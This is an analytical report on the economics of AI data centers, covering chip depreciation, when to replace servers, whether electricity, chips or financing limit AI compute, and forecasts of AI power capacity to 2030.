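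A rising rent on a four-year-old chip is hard to reconcile with an economic life of two to three years. Burry attributes the high rents to shortages of memory and power instead of the durability of the chips, and expects rents to fall once the shortages ease and Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips arrive in volume. Nvidia's forecast partly supports him. Duprey reports that Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said in August that supply would limit sales at least through the company's 2028 fiscal year, which ends in January 2028. So the 2026 rents are good evidence of a chip's value during a shortage, but an H100 from 2023 on a six-year depreciation schedule has to earn money until 2029, when the shortage may be over.

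Burry also disputes a chart in Nvidia's September investor presentation that showed AI servers keeping much of their value for more than five years. According to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*, the chart uses a Silicon Data model that adds up the rents a chip should earn over an eight-year life. If so, the chart is a forecast of rents and provides no independent evidence that the chips will last. Sale prices would be better evidence, but few used AI chips are sold.

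Burry draws a comparison with the computer-leasing business of the late 1960s. Leasing companies bought IBM mainframes, depreciated them over eight years rather than IBM's four, and undercut IBM's rents. The machines kept working, but rents collapsed when IBM launched the next-generation System/370, and by 1970 the leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80%. The comparison shows that a working machine can be a bad investment. It is less useful for predicting when AI rents will fall, because a power shortage can keep new chips off the market, whereas mainframes did not need new substations.

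### When to replace old chips

An owner who is deciding whether to replace working servers can ignore what they cost, because that money is gone. The choice depends on what each set of servers will earn from now on:

$$R_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{new}} - K_{\text{new}} > R_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{old}}$$

Here *R* is yearly revenue per megawatt, *C* is yearly running cost, and *K* is the yearly capital cost of the new servers. *K* is the price of the new servers minus the resale value of the old ones, divided by the years the new ones will be in use, plus interest. When the left side is larger, the owner should replace the old servers.

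Suppose a full megawatt of H100s earns $9 million a year and costs $1.5 million to run, which leaves $7.5 million. GB200s do about 1.7 times as much computing with the same power. If customers pay the same price for each unit of computing, a megawatt of GB200s would earn $15.3 million a year. GB200 servers cost $30 million per megawatt. The table ignores interest and resale.

| Case | New chips, after running and capital cost | Old chips, after running cost | Better choice |
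|---|---|---|---|
| New chips last six years | $8.8 million | $7.5 million | Replace |
| New chips last four years | $6.3 million | $7.5 million | Keep |
| Six years, price of computing halves | $1.2 million | $3.0 million | Keep |
| Six years, new chips do three times the computing | $20.5 million | $7.5 million | Replace |

In the first case, interest at 8% on an average balance of $15 million would cost $1.2 million a year and remove nearly all of the advantage of replacing the chips. Three months without revenue during the refit would cost another $1.9 million. An owner would therefore usually skip one generation and replace its chips when the gain is closer to threefold.

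When running costs are equal and revenue is proportional to computing, the rule becomes simpler. If the new chips do *g* times as much computing per megawatt, replacement pays when

$$(g - 1) \times R_{\text{old}} > K_{\text{new}}$$

With *g* at 1.7 and a capital cost of $5 million a year, replacement is worthwhile only if the old chips earn more than about $7.1 million per megawatt. High rents for old chips therefore make replacement more attractive, as long as the site is full and the owner can get new chips. A shortage that raises the rent of an H100 also raises the value of the extra computing that a newer chip would do in its place.

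The result changes if the owner also has an empty megawatt. New chips in the empty hall earn $8.8 million a year after their capital cost, and the old ones keep earning $7.5 million, for a total of $16.3 million. Putting the new chips in the old hall would leave the other hall empty and earn only $8.8 million. Old servers should therefore run for as long as they earn more than they cost to run, provided chips are scarcer than power. If power is scarcer, the owner should replace them sooner, once new chips would earn more in the same space after their capital cost.

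Scarce power can also lower the resale price of old chips, because a buyer needs somewhere to plug them in. If every hall is full, the chips may sell for very little even though identical ones in a running hall earn high rents. A shortage of chips, by contrast, raises resale prices. Contracts can also delay replacement, because an owner who has promised a customer a particular cluster for five years cannot replace it after three without the customer's consent.

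The first row also shows the value of the power supply itself. A powered megawatt is worth up to $8.8 million a year, before the cost of the building, to a company that can fill it with chips that last six years. That figure falls to $6.3 million if the chips last four years and $3.8 million if they last three. A landlord collects only $1.2 million to $2.3 million of that, but the tenant would lose about $3.9 million a year on the servers, before paying any rent, if the price of computing halved and the chips lasted only three years.

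### Chips that wait for power

Depreciation starts when a company puts an asset into service. Until then, the asset's cost stays on the balance sheet as construction in progress, a category that also covers unfinished buildings. Meta had $50.5 billion there at the end of 2025, up from $26.8 billion a year earlier, according to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*. Burry counts more than $400 billion at Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle, and warns that some of it may be Nvidia chips losing value in warehouses, as Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Hyperscalers Are Hiding $3 Trillion In AI Liabilities* reported. Outsiders can't tell how much of the total is chips.

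Suppose a company buys servers for a megawatt for $30 million, but they sit in storage for a year because the substation is late. They would have earned $12 million in that year, and rents fall by 30% a year, roughly what they would fall if they tracked the 40% yearly improvement in efficiency. Over six years of service, the servers would have earned $35.3 million if they had started on time. Because they start a year late, they earn 30% less in each year of service, or $24.7 million in total. The delay costs the company $10.6 million in revenue and about $2.4 million in interest, but it records no depreciation for that year and still shows the servers at $30 million on its books.

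If rents hold steady, as they have for older chips in 2026, a chip stored for a year earns most of its revenue a year late rather than losing it. The cost of leaving chips idle is therefore hard to see during a computing shortage and would appear when the shortage ended. A GB200 stored for a year also has less time to earn revenue before Vera Rubin racks become widely available, and by then it will be just as outdated as one that spent the year running.

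Ordering chips in smaller batches limits how much a buyer can lose to depreciation. Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella has said he did not want to be stuck with a huge amount of one generation of chips. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Microsoft spent $45.2 billion instead of the expected $50.7 billion because some partners delivered data center capacity late, according to ServerNews. The company also cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, to $170 billion. ServerNews reports that in one quarter, Microsoft shortened the time between delivery and first use of new equipment, including GPUs, by about 20% in its largest regions. A smaller company that has to order chips well in advance to keep its place in line has less room to adjust.

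### How accounts can miss a loss in value

Straight-line depreciation assumes that a server loses the same value every year, but a chip that competes with better ones loses most of its value early. If rents fall by 30% a year, a server earns about three quarters of its six-year revenue in the first three years. By then, its book value is still half the purchase price, or $15 million in the $30 million example, but only about a quarter of the revenue remains. A method that charges more in the early years would track the decline better. If rents held steady, the straight-line charge would be about right, so the dispute over servers' useful lives is partly about the future price of computing.

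American accounting rules include a check for overvalued equipment, but it catches the problem late. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains that a company compares the book value with all the cash it expects the equipment to bring in, without discounting cash that arrives later. Suppose servers with a book value of $15 million should bring in $16 million, spread evenly over their last three years. At a 10% discount rate, that cash is worth only $13.3 million today, but the company records no loss because $16 million is more than $15 million. If the forecast drops to $14 million, the servers fail the test and the company must write them down to fair value, about $11.6 million. A $2 million drop in the forecast would then cause an immediate loss of $3.4 million.

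The test usually covers groups of assets, so profitable new servers can offset old ones in the same group. It also relies on management's forecasts, which Rajgopal thinks tend to be optimistic.

Investors have trouble checking this because the largest technology companies do not list depreciation as a separate expense on their income statements. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* contrasts them with two railroad companies that list it separately. A new US rule will require the breakdown, but most companies will not have to apply it until 2028.

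Amazon already publishes depreciation and amortization for its cloud business in some quarters. The charge rose 66%, from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $7.3 billion a year later, while sales rose 28%. It grew from 15% of sales to 19%, so the cost of the building boom is affecting reported profits even with asset lives of five to six years.

Separate totals will still not show how old the chips are or what they earn. Rajgopal, an accounting professor, tried to reconstruct Meta's chip fleet from public data and argues that companies should disclose enough for investors to check chips' useful lives and returns separately. A chip can stay in use for the six years its owner predicted and still earn less than the money invested in it could have earned elsewhere.

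## Is electricity the tightest limit, or are chips and money?

The tightest limit differs between companies and has changed over time. In 2025 the common view in the United States was that electricity was the tightest limit. In 2026 chips and memory were at least as scarce, although some companies still had chips they couldn't plug in. Money mostly limits companies that have to borrow for each new site.

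### The case for electricity

In its early 2025 paper *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the Washington think tank CSIS called electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing. Its main evidence is how developers behave. They choose sites by how soon they can get power, ahead of the price of power or access to land. xAI rented gas generators in Memphis even though their electricity costs far more than a large plant's. According to CSIS, hyperscalers couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already owned, so buying more chips was a secondary concern.

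CSIS also argues that the US lacks dependable power plants. The rated capacity of all US plants grew by 172 GW between 2010 and early 2025, to 1,318 GW, but grid planners count only what a plant is likely to deliver when demand peaks. PJM counts 95% of rated capacity for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar, so replacing 1 GW of coal takes about 6.5 GW of solar. By those ratings, the country's dependable capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have shrunk. CSIS concludes that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of dependable capacity in the same region. A gas plant whose turbine was ordered in early 2025 probably won't run until 2030 or later.

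The national estimate is rough because other grid operators rate their plants differently. The argument from timing does not depend on that estimate, because a new transmission line takes longer to build than a data center.

### The case that buyers can pay their way around it

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argues that power is a weaker limit than people think. It attributes decades of flat US electricity supply to flat demand, not to an inability to build, as many people assume. If Americans had wanted more power than the country could build, prices should have risen, but after inflation they have barely changed in 20 years.

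The newsletter assumes that US AI data centers will need 100 GW by 2030 and adds up ways to supply it:

- **Gas.** GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three big turbine makers, plan to build more than 200 GW of turbines through 2030.
- **Solar.** At 2024's pace of 40 GW a year, the country would add 200 GW in five years, enough for about 40 GW of data centers.
- **Flexible demand.** Data centers that cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25%, at the busiest times, could fit about 76 GW onto the existing grid.

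The gas figure covers the whole world. US customers recently provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If turbine sales follow those shares, about 70 GW of the planned output would go to the United States, and planners would count on about 57 GW of that at peak. Utilities and factories also want those turbines, so gas could supply most of the 100 GW only if AI companies outbid other buyers. Epoch AI expects them to, because turbines cost little compared with chips.

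The estimate for flexible demand comes from the Duke University study, which left out the limits of local power lines. Epoch AI also worries that the study is too optimistic, since nobody has tried flexible demand at close to 100 GW.

Much of the disagreement between CSIS and Epoch AI is about whether data centers will accept occasional cuts in grid power. CSIS finds no spare capacity because it looks at the hours of highest demand, while Epoch AI finds plenty because it looks at the rest of the year. A data center can use that spare capacity if it can draw less power from the grid for about 85 hours a year. One that promises its customers nearly 100% uptime would need batteries or generators to do this.

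Epoch AI expects power problems to add months to construction, not years. So far that has been about right for campuses that arranged their power before building. The sites that reached a gigawatt in 2026 did so two to four months later than Epoch AI had forecast. The estimate is too optimistic for some others, such as the tents at Meta's Prometheus campus that may wait nearly two years for a power plant.

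### Electricity's share of the cost

A megawatt of IT equipment running at 80% of capacity on average, in a building with a PUE of 1.2, uses about 8,400 MWh a year. At 8.6 cents per kWh, the average US industrial price in 2025, that electricity costs $0.72 million. The table compares this with the other yearly costs, using Epoch AI's construction and hardware prices and 7% interest on half the purchase price, which is roughly the average loan balance.

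| Cost | Per megawatt per year |
|---|---|
| Servers: $30 million over six years | $5.0 million |
| Building and its equipment: $14 million over 25 years | $0.6 million |
| Interest | $1.5 million |
| Electricity | $0.7 million |
| Staff, maintenance and other running costs | $0.8 million |
| **Total** | **$8.6 million** |

Electricity is about 8% of the yearly cost. If its price doubled, the total would rise from $8.6 million to $9.3 million, and if it tripled, to $10.0 million. Epoch AI says that chips cost roughly ten times as much as power in the largest data centers. Here the servers cost seven times as much as power, and the ratio would be ten if they lasted four years instead of six.

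Wholesale power prices in PJM, the largest US grid, rose from $77.78 to $136.53 per MWh in a year, according to *AI just became an electricity procurement problem* (Sora, 2026). This matches the 76% increase that Ostrovsky reports for the first quarter of 2026. PJM's market monitor attributes up to a quarter of that increase to data centers. An increase of this size adds about $0.5 million, or 6%, to the annual cost of a megawatt of AI computing capacity.

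How much an owner can afford to pay for electricity depends on its revenue. At $12 million of revenue per megawatt, the price could rise to about 49 cents per kWh before the costs in the table exceeded revenue. At CoreWeave's average of $9.2 million, the limit is about 16 cents, less than double the 2025 price. A cloud company whose customers pay low prices under old contracts could therefore lose money on expensive power, unless those contracts let it pass on the cost. For an AI lab or a company signing contracts at 2026 prices, a doubling of the electricity price is a minor expense.

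### When money can't shorten a queue

Electricity can be scarce even when its price is low. In most markets, a shortage raises the price until some buyers drop out, but regulators control what utilities charge, and most utilities grant grid connections in the order that requests arrive. A developer willing to pay ten times the going rate can therefore still be unable to get a megawatt before 2031.

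The earlier replacement example gives an idea of how much a developer might pay for power. A powered megawatt was worth up to $8.8 million a year to a tenant who could fill it with new chips, before subtracting the cost of the building, or about 12 times its electricity bill. If electricity were sold like oil, much of that difference would go to whoever could supply more of it.

Money does buy some ways around the queue. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which used gas turbines to get a 140 MW data center running in 122 days. But turbines have their own waiting list. A company that pays another buyer for an earlier place on it can open sooner, but the factory delivers no more turbines that year. Higher prices increase the total only when manufacturers expand, and Siemens does not expect to reach 30 GW a year until 2028. The cost argument is therefore stronger for capacity in 2029 and 2030 than for next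 year, and stronger for one large company than for the whole industry.

The same reasoning applies to chips, because a buyer can't get more of them at any price once the factories have sold their output.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory mounted beside the processor, so a shortage of either limits how many chips companies can ship. By late 2025 the Korean memory maker SK Hynix had sold all the HBM it could make through 2026, and Nvidia had a reported $500 billion of orders, according to *Ten things I'm thinking about AI part 2* (2025). The essay still calls energy the real limit, because new power supplies take longer to build.

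Ordinary memory also became scarce. Alderson's blog post *Is the AI compute crunch here?* reports that the price of a common type rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson thinks most data center delays come from shortages of power, memory, chips and construction workers, not from financing. He argues that no amount of money will get a data center running until memory is easier to get. The price rise is strong evidence that memory was scarce, but his explanation of the delays is a blogger's judgment.

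Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis also expects chips and memory to be the limit by 2030, according to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, a summary of one of his interviews. He thinks the United States can add about 20 GW of power a year and that "scaling power in the US will not be a problem." CSIS used SemiAnalysis's data center forecasts to argue the opposite. They agree that developers plan to build a lot but disagree about whether utilities and turbine makers can keep up.

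Chip output is growing quickly, though more slowly than it did in 2023. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

### Money, and how Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

The Information calls capital the main bottleneck, and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost of a gigawatt of computing capacity at up to $50 billion. It made that case alongside a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that depend on outside money. In late 2025, *Thoughts on the AI buildout* estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic were responsible for about $100 billion a year of capital spending, most of it by partners such as Amazon and Microsoft, while their combined revenue was $20 billion.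 To finance that spending, lenders have to expect much higher revenue in the future.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic to test whether financing limits AI computing. In November 2025 the company announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing, when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt for the plan, much of which investors committed before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

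Separate debt finances the chips and the buildings. For the chips, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up for this one deal. The company buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the investors, who can claim the servers if Anthropic stops paying. The chip company Broadcom, which benefits when customers install more TPUs, has promised to cover some of the losses on $30 billion of the debt.

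| Part of the debt | Amount | Broadcom's guarantee | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, repaid first | $6 billion | Yes | 1 point above US Treasury bonds |
| A2, also repaid before B | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B, repaid last | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

Five projects with 1.43 GW of IT power borrowed $15.2 billion for their buildings, or about $10.6 million per megawatt. That is about three quarters of Epoch AI's figure for the typical cost of a building and its equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. One of the projects, Lake Mariner, pays 7.75% interest even with Google's support, so lenders still see some risk.

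Broadcom's guarantee makes the debt cheaper, and the B investors show that some people would lend without it. If the A2 debt had cost 8.5% instead of 5.75%, the interest would have been $660 million a year higher, or about $0.7 million per megawatt. Doubling the price of electricity would add about as much. The guarantee is probably worth less than this, because the B investors also charge more for being repaid last.

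Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the main limit in the near term. The case supports that conclusion for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, but it is weaker evidence that the method can work at a much larger scale. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 GW this way through 2028. On the same terms, that would take around $690 billion of debt and up to $580 billion of guarantees, although the guarantees shrink as customers pay. Epoch AI expects lenders to grow more comfortable as the first deals perform, but a missed payment on one deal would make them more cautious about the rest.

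The largest companies have less trouble paying. Rabobank expects the five largest hyperscalers to invest $745 billion to $775 billion in 2026. At $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, that would pay for about 25 GW, while the world seems to have added about 15 GW that year. Some of the money goes to sites that open later or to equipment unrelated to AI, but these companies can afford more capacity than they can open.

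### What each limit would look like in the data

| Tightest limit | Expected signs | Signs in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power and buildings | Chips in storage, cloud orders that companies can't fill | Microsoft's chips without power, finished tents without power at Prometheus |
| Chips and memory | Powered halls with empty racks, memory makers with nothing left to sell | HBM sold out through 2026, a near-fourfold rise in the price of ordinary memory |
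| Money | Failed loans, powered sites where nobody is building | Anthropic's suppliers had to guarantee most of its debt, but it found lenders |
| Customers | Falling rents, idle servers | Higher rents, even for old chips |

The clearest evidence that power is the tightest limit comes from late 2025. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with electricity. Stonepeak's *The Grid Can't Wait and Neither Can America* reports that Microsoft disclosed $80 billion of cloud orders it could not fill because of power constraints, and that 26% of the data center capacity expected in 2025 was delayed. Stonepeak invests in infrastructure, so it benefits from concern about power, but Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that was costing it sales.

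The main sign of these limits in 2026 was a shortage of computing of every kind. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that Anthropic tightened its usage limits, had more outages, and lost some business customers to competitors. Labs have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), so a lab that grows faster than planned runs short. Flat monthly subscriptions make this worse because heavy users cost more than they pay. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes labs responding by capping usage and steering people to smaller models. Anthropic also turned to a rival's site, Elon Musk's Colossus, for computing, according to Parekh's *Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*.

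High rents and usage caps rule out a lack of customers, but they don't show which input is short. Nvidia's August forecast that supply will limit its sales until at least January 2028 is more informative. If most buyers had large numbers of chips waiting for power, many would postpone their next order, and Nvidia would not expect to sell everything it can make. This suggests that chips are the limit for the industry in 2026. The inference is uncertain because buyers may keep ordering to hold their place in line. Microsoft, for one, was still waiting for late buildings in the September quarter.

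Expert opinion has changed partly because the question changed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Epoch AI, April 2025) looked at what the largest single AI system would need in 2030. That system would draw 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The paper found that companies could probably get the chips and the money but perhaps not that much power in one place. In its December newsletter, Epoch AI asked whether the whole country could find 100 GW. That is easier in one respect, because companies can spread the load over many sites, so both answers can be right.

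A single lab's computing capacity can also grow faster than the world's supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its yearly spending has been quadrupling. Even in a year when nobody can build more data centers or buy more chips, a lab with that much money can outbid companies that value existing capacity less.

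### Demand for tokens against supply

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year, while hardware capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. If both trends last, the ratio of demand to supply would nearly triple every year.

Demand, measured in tokens processed, had been growing around 10-fold a year by two counts. Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the newsletter *Exponential View* put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Based on chip sales, the arithmetic capacity of the world's AI chips grows 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower of the two limits growth in supply.

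Epoch AI separately estimated demand from software engineers, who use AI the most heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and some Apple engineers reportedly have a daily AI allowance of $300. If the world's roughly 14 million developers who use AI every day used it as heavily as people at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. At 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce about 6 billion output tokens a second at the end of 2025. If demand grows 10-fold a year and supply 3.4-fold, demand would overtake supply within five months on the high estimate and after about three years on the low one.

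The growth figure for demand is also flawed because it counts the tokens providers have processed, which can't exceed what their hardware can produce. If tokens grew 10-fold while hardware capacity grew 3.4-fold, each unit of hardware must have served about three times as many tokens as the year before. Smaller models, better software and busier chips could all explain that. Epoch AI doesn't know how many of the tokens came from large models, and falling prices also encouraged people to use more. The 10-fold figure therefore overstates how quickly hardware needs are growing, unless providers run out of ways to serve more tokens with the same hardware.

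If a shortage comes, Epoch AI expects the price of tokens from large models to rise, with companies buying them for valuable work such as coding. Everyone else would move to smaller models, which are improving so quickly that ordinary users might lose little.

### China has the power but not the chips

China is a useful test because it has plenty of electricity and few advanced chips. It generated 10.6 trillion kWh in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, and plans to add 1,500 GW of capacity by 2030, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. OpenAI has warned that this "electron gap" threatens American leadership in AI. The analyst Rui Ma toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and reported that people there treat energy as a "solved problem" (Fortune, 2025). If electricity were the tightest limit everywhere, China should have the largest AI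 data centers.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, which has about 170 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put that at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Colossus 2 has grown since, and the share is now about 5.5%, based on the latest estimate of its capacity, 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

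| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |

Horinger has 14% of Colossus 2's power but a much smaller share of its computing, because Huawei's Ascend chips do about 40% as much arithmetic per megawatt. With Nvidia's GB200s, Horinger's 170 MW could power about 200,000 H100-equivalents. The site also seems to have electricity to spare. Its substation can carry 304 MW, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, and only about 76% of the racks in the wider Horinger area hold servers. Empty racks in powered buildings are consistent with a chip shortage.

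Cheap electricity lets Chinese companies make up for some of this by using more chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system beats Nvidia's GB200 rack by combining 384 weaker chips and drawing four times the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Electricity in some Chinese regions cost $56 per MWh in 2025, so the extra power is affordable. But the method requires more chips, which China lacks.

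Another Chinese company, Z.ai, has opened a data center that is described as a gigawatt site and uses only Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* notes that China can build data centers much faster than it can make the chips to fill them. Horinger holds roughly 113,000 chips, or 665 per megawatt. At that density, a full gigawatt would take 665,000 chips, over 80% of the 812,000 that Huawei shipped in 2025, so much of Z.ai's site is probably still empty. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates, with great uncertainty, that all of China had roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents in the spring of 2026, about twice what Colossus 2 holds now.

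China's shortage of AI chips will probably last for years, mainly because it lacks enough memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia also gets nearly 3 times as much computing out of each gigabyte in 2026 and 9 times as much in 2028, so its total computing output is about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping US export controls, gives a similar figure. By its estimate, even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

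The United States could ease the limit on China's chip supply faster than Chinese factories can, by allowing more exports. CFR estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. With that many chips, China could build some of the world's largest AI data centers, and it already has the electricity to run them.

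## How much AI capacity could be running by 2030?

Published forecasts imply that AI data centers worldwide will have about 90 to 190 GW of facility power in 2030, two to four times the roughly 45 GW they have now. Even at the top of that range, AI computing would grow more slowly than it has in recent years, unless chips improve much faster.

The range is wide partly because forecasters count different things. Their forecasts differ in whether they cover all data centers or only AI, the world or only the United States, and capacity or electricity use.

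### Capacity and average use

The IEA's 2025 forecast put data centers' electricity use at about 945 TWh in 2030, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI*. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average draw would be:

$$\frac{945{,}000\text{ GWh}}{8{,}760\text{ hours}} \approx 108\text{ GW}$$

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* projects that global data center capacity of all kinds will double from 120 GW to 240 GW by 2030, with three quarters of the increase for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the outlook puts data centers' electricity use in 2030 at 1,000 TWh, an average of 114 GW. Data centers would therefore draw about 48% of their capacity on average.

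Other forecasters' figures imply similar or somewhat higher ratios. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, forecasts 290 GW and over 1,200 TWh in 2030, a ratio of about 47%. For the United States alone, S&P Global (2025) forecast 134 GW, and S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* forecasts 728 TWh, which implies average power use of 62% of that capacity. Gartner's 290 GW is almost three times the IEA's 108 GW, but their electricity forecasts differ by only about a quarter.

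The IEA's figures for electricity use and capacity are hard to reconcile with how AI sites usually run. AI accounts for about 75% of the growth in electricity use, or roughly 375 TWh a year. Spread over 90 GW of new AI capacity, that averages 48% of full power, while Epoch AI considers 60% to 80% typical. The average may be low because many of the new data halls will open late in the decade and fill up gradually. If they were all filled by 2030 and ran at 70% of full power, they would use about 550 TWh a year, and the IEA's electricity forecast would be too low.

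### Extrapolating trends

The simplest method takes a recent growth rate and continues it. In EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper by the power industry's research institute and Epoch AI, the starting point was 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States. The paper tried four growth rates:

| What continues to grow | Growth in power per year | World AI capacity in 2030 |
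|---|---|---|
| Computing power of installed Nvidia chips (2.3-fold a year), divided by efficiency gains of 1.4-fold | 64% | 120 GW |
| Chip production, at an aggressive pace | 70% | 140 GW |
| Hyperscalers' spending, at its 2025 pace | 40% | 100 GW |
| Hyperscalers' spending, at Bloomberg Intelligence's slower forecast | 5% | 60 GW |

Its headline estimate of over 100 GW worldwide and over 50 GW in the United States is based on the three faster rates. Small errors in the starting point or the rate compound over five years. Growth of 64% from 10 GW at the start of 2025 gives 16 GW by the end of that year, but Epoch AI's later count of chips gave 30 GW. Starting from 30 GW instead, the same rate gives about 360 GW by the end of 2030, three times the original estimate.

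CSIS's *The AI Power Surge*, from early 2025, extrapolated spending on generative AI and assumed that the price of an H100-equivalent falls by 48% a year. It used these to calculate how many chips companies could buy and how much power those chips would need. In its fastest scenario, US demand rises from 4 GW in 2024 to 84 GW in 2030, at a total cost of $2.35 trillion.

That scenario assumes the boom lasts at least eight years, as in the industrialization of the late 19th century. CSIS also modeled a boom that fades in 2028, like the spread of personal computers, and one that was already ending in early 2025, like the dot-com bubble. Hyperscalers' spending has kept growing since then, which rules out the dot-com scenario. The choice between the other two depends on how useful AI will be in 2028, which is hard to predict from past spending.

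### Counting chips, projects and power plants

Analysts can also start from equipment that companies have bought or ordered. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) counted shipments of servers and AI chips. They assumed each AI chip stays in service for five years, estimated its average power draw, and added the electricity used for storage, networking and cooling. Their central estimate is that US data centers will use 649 TWh in 2030, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh when all the uncertainties are combined.

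Smith and colleagues, who work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, also changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | US electricity use in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips installed | 578 TWh |
| 15% more specialized AI chips, such as Google's | 664 TWh |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh |
| Servers that answer requests work harder and use more power when idle | 782 TWh |

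The result depends more on how heavily servers are used than on how many chips are delivered. The model also leaves out shortages of grid power, so it may count chips as running when they are in storage. Smith (2025), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, says that orders and construction can support a forecast for three to four years, and that longer forecasts are "much more speculative".

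A third group of forecasters counts planned data centers and assumes that some fraction will open. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) describes three scenarios for the United States:

- **Low, 9% of US electricity in 2030:** most sites under construction open, along with 25% of those in advanced planning.
- **Medium, 13%:** all sites under construction open, 75% of those in advanced planning and 10% of those in early planning.
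- **High, 17%:** all sites under construction and in advanced planning open, and 30% of those in early planning.

These scenarios run from 380 to 790 TWh. The low one seems too cautious about sites under construction, since all five sites in Epoch AI's 2025 forecast have opened, though late. The fractions for sites still in planning are guesses. Counting projects can also miss capacity, because a site started in 2028 can still open by 2030. Colossus 2, for example, took about 15 months to reach a gigawatt.

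The research firm BloombergNEF used both methods and got very different answers. Its main forecast, based on projects it considers likely to go ahead, is 118 GW of US data centers in 2030 (*Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook*, 2026). Its forecast based on expected deliveries of AI chips is 42 GW higher, and the gap grows to 63 GW by 2033 (Utility Dive, 2026). If both forecasts are right, chipmakers will deliver far more chips than US data centers have power for, and some chips will go abroad or wait for power. More likely, companies will plan more sites or order fewer chips.

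Finally, forecasters can estimate how much power the grid could supply. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie calculates that the United States needs 16.4 GW of new gas plants a year through 2035 to meet expected demand, but the country added only 4 GW a year between 2023 and 2025, according to ITPro's *Data center industry faces ticking power time bomb*. The grid operator PJM has 78 GW of committed data center load and 36 GW of dependable new generation on the way. Utility Dive reported a Bank of America estimate that the country may need more than 230 GW of new generating capacity within five years, of which regulated utilities plan to build about 93 GW.

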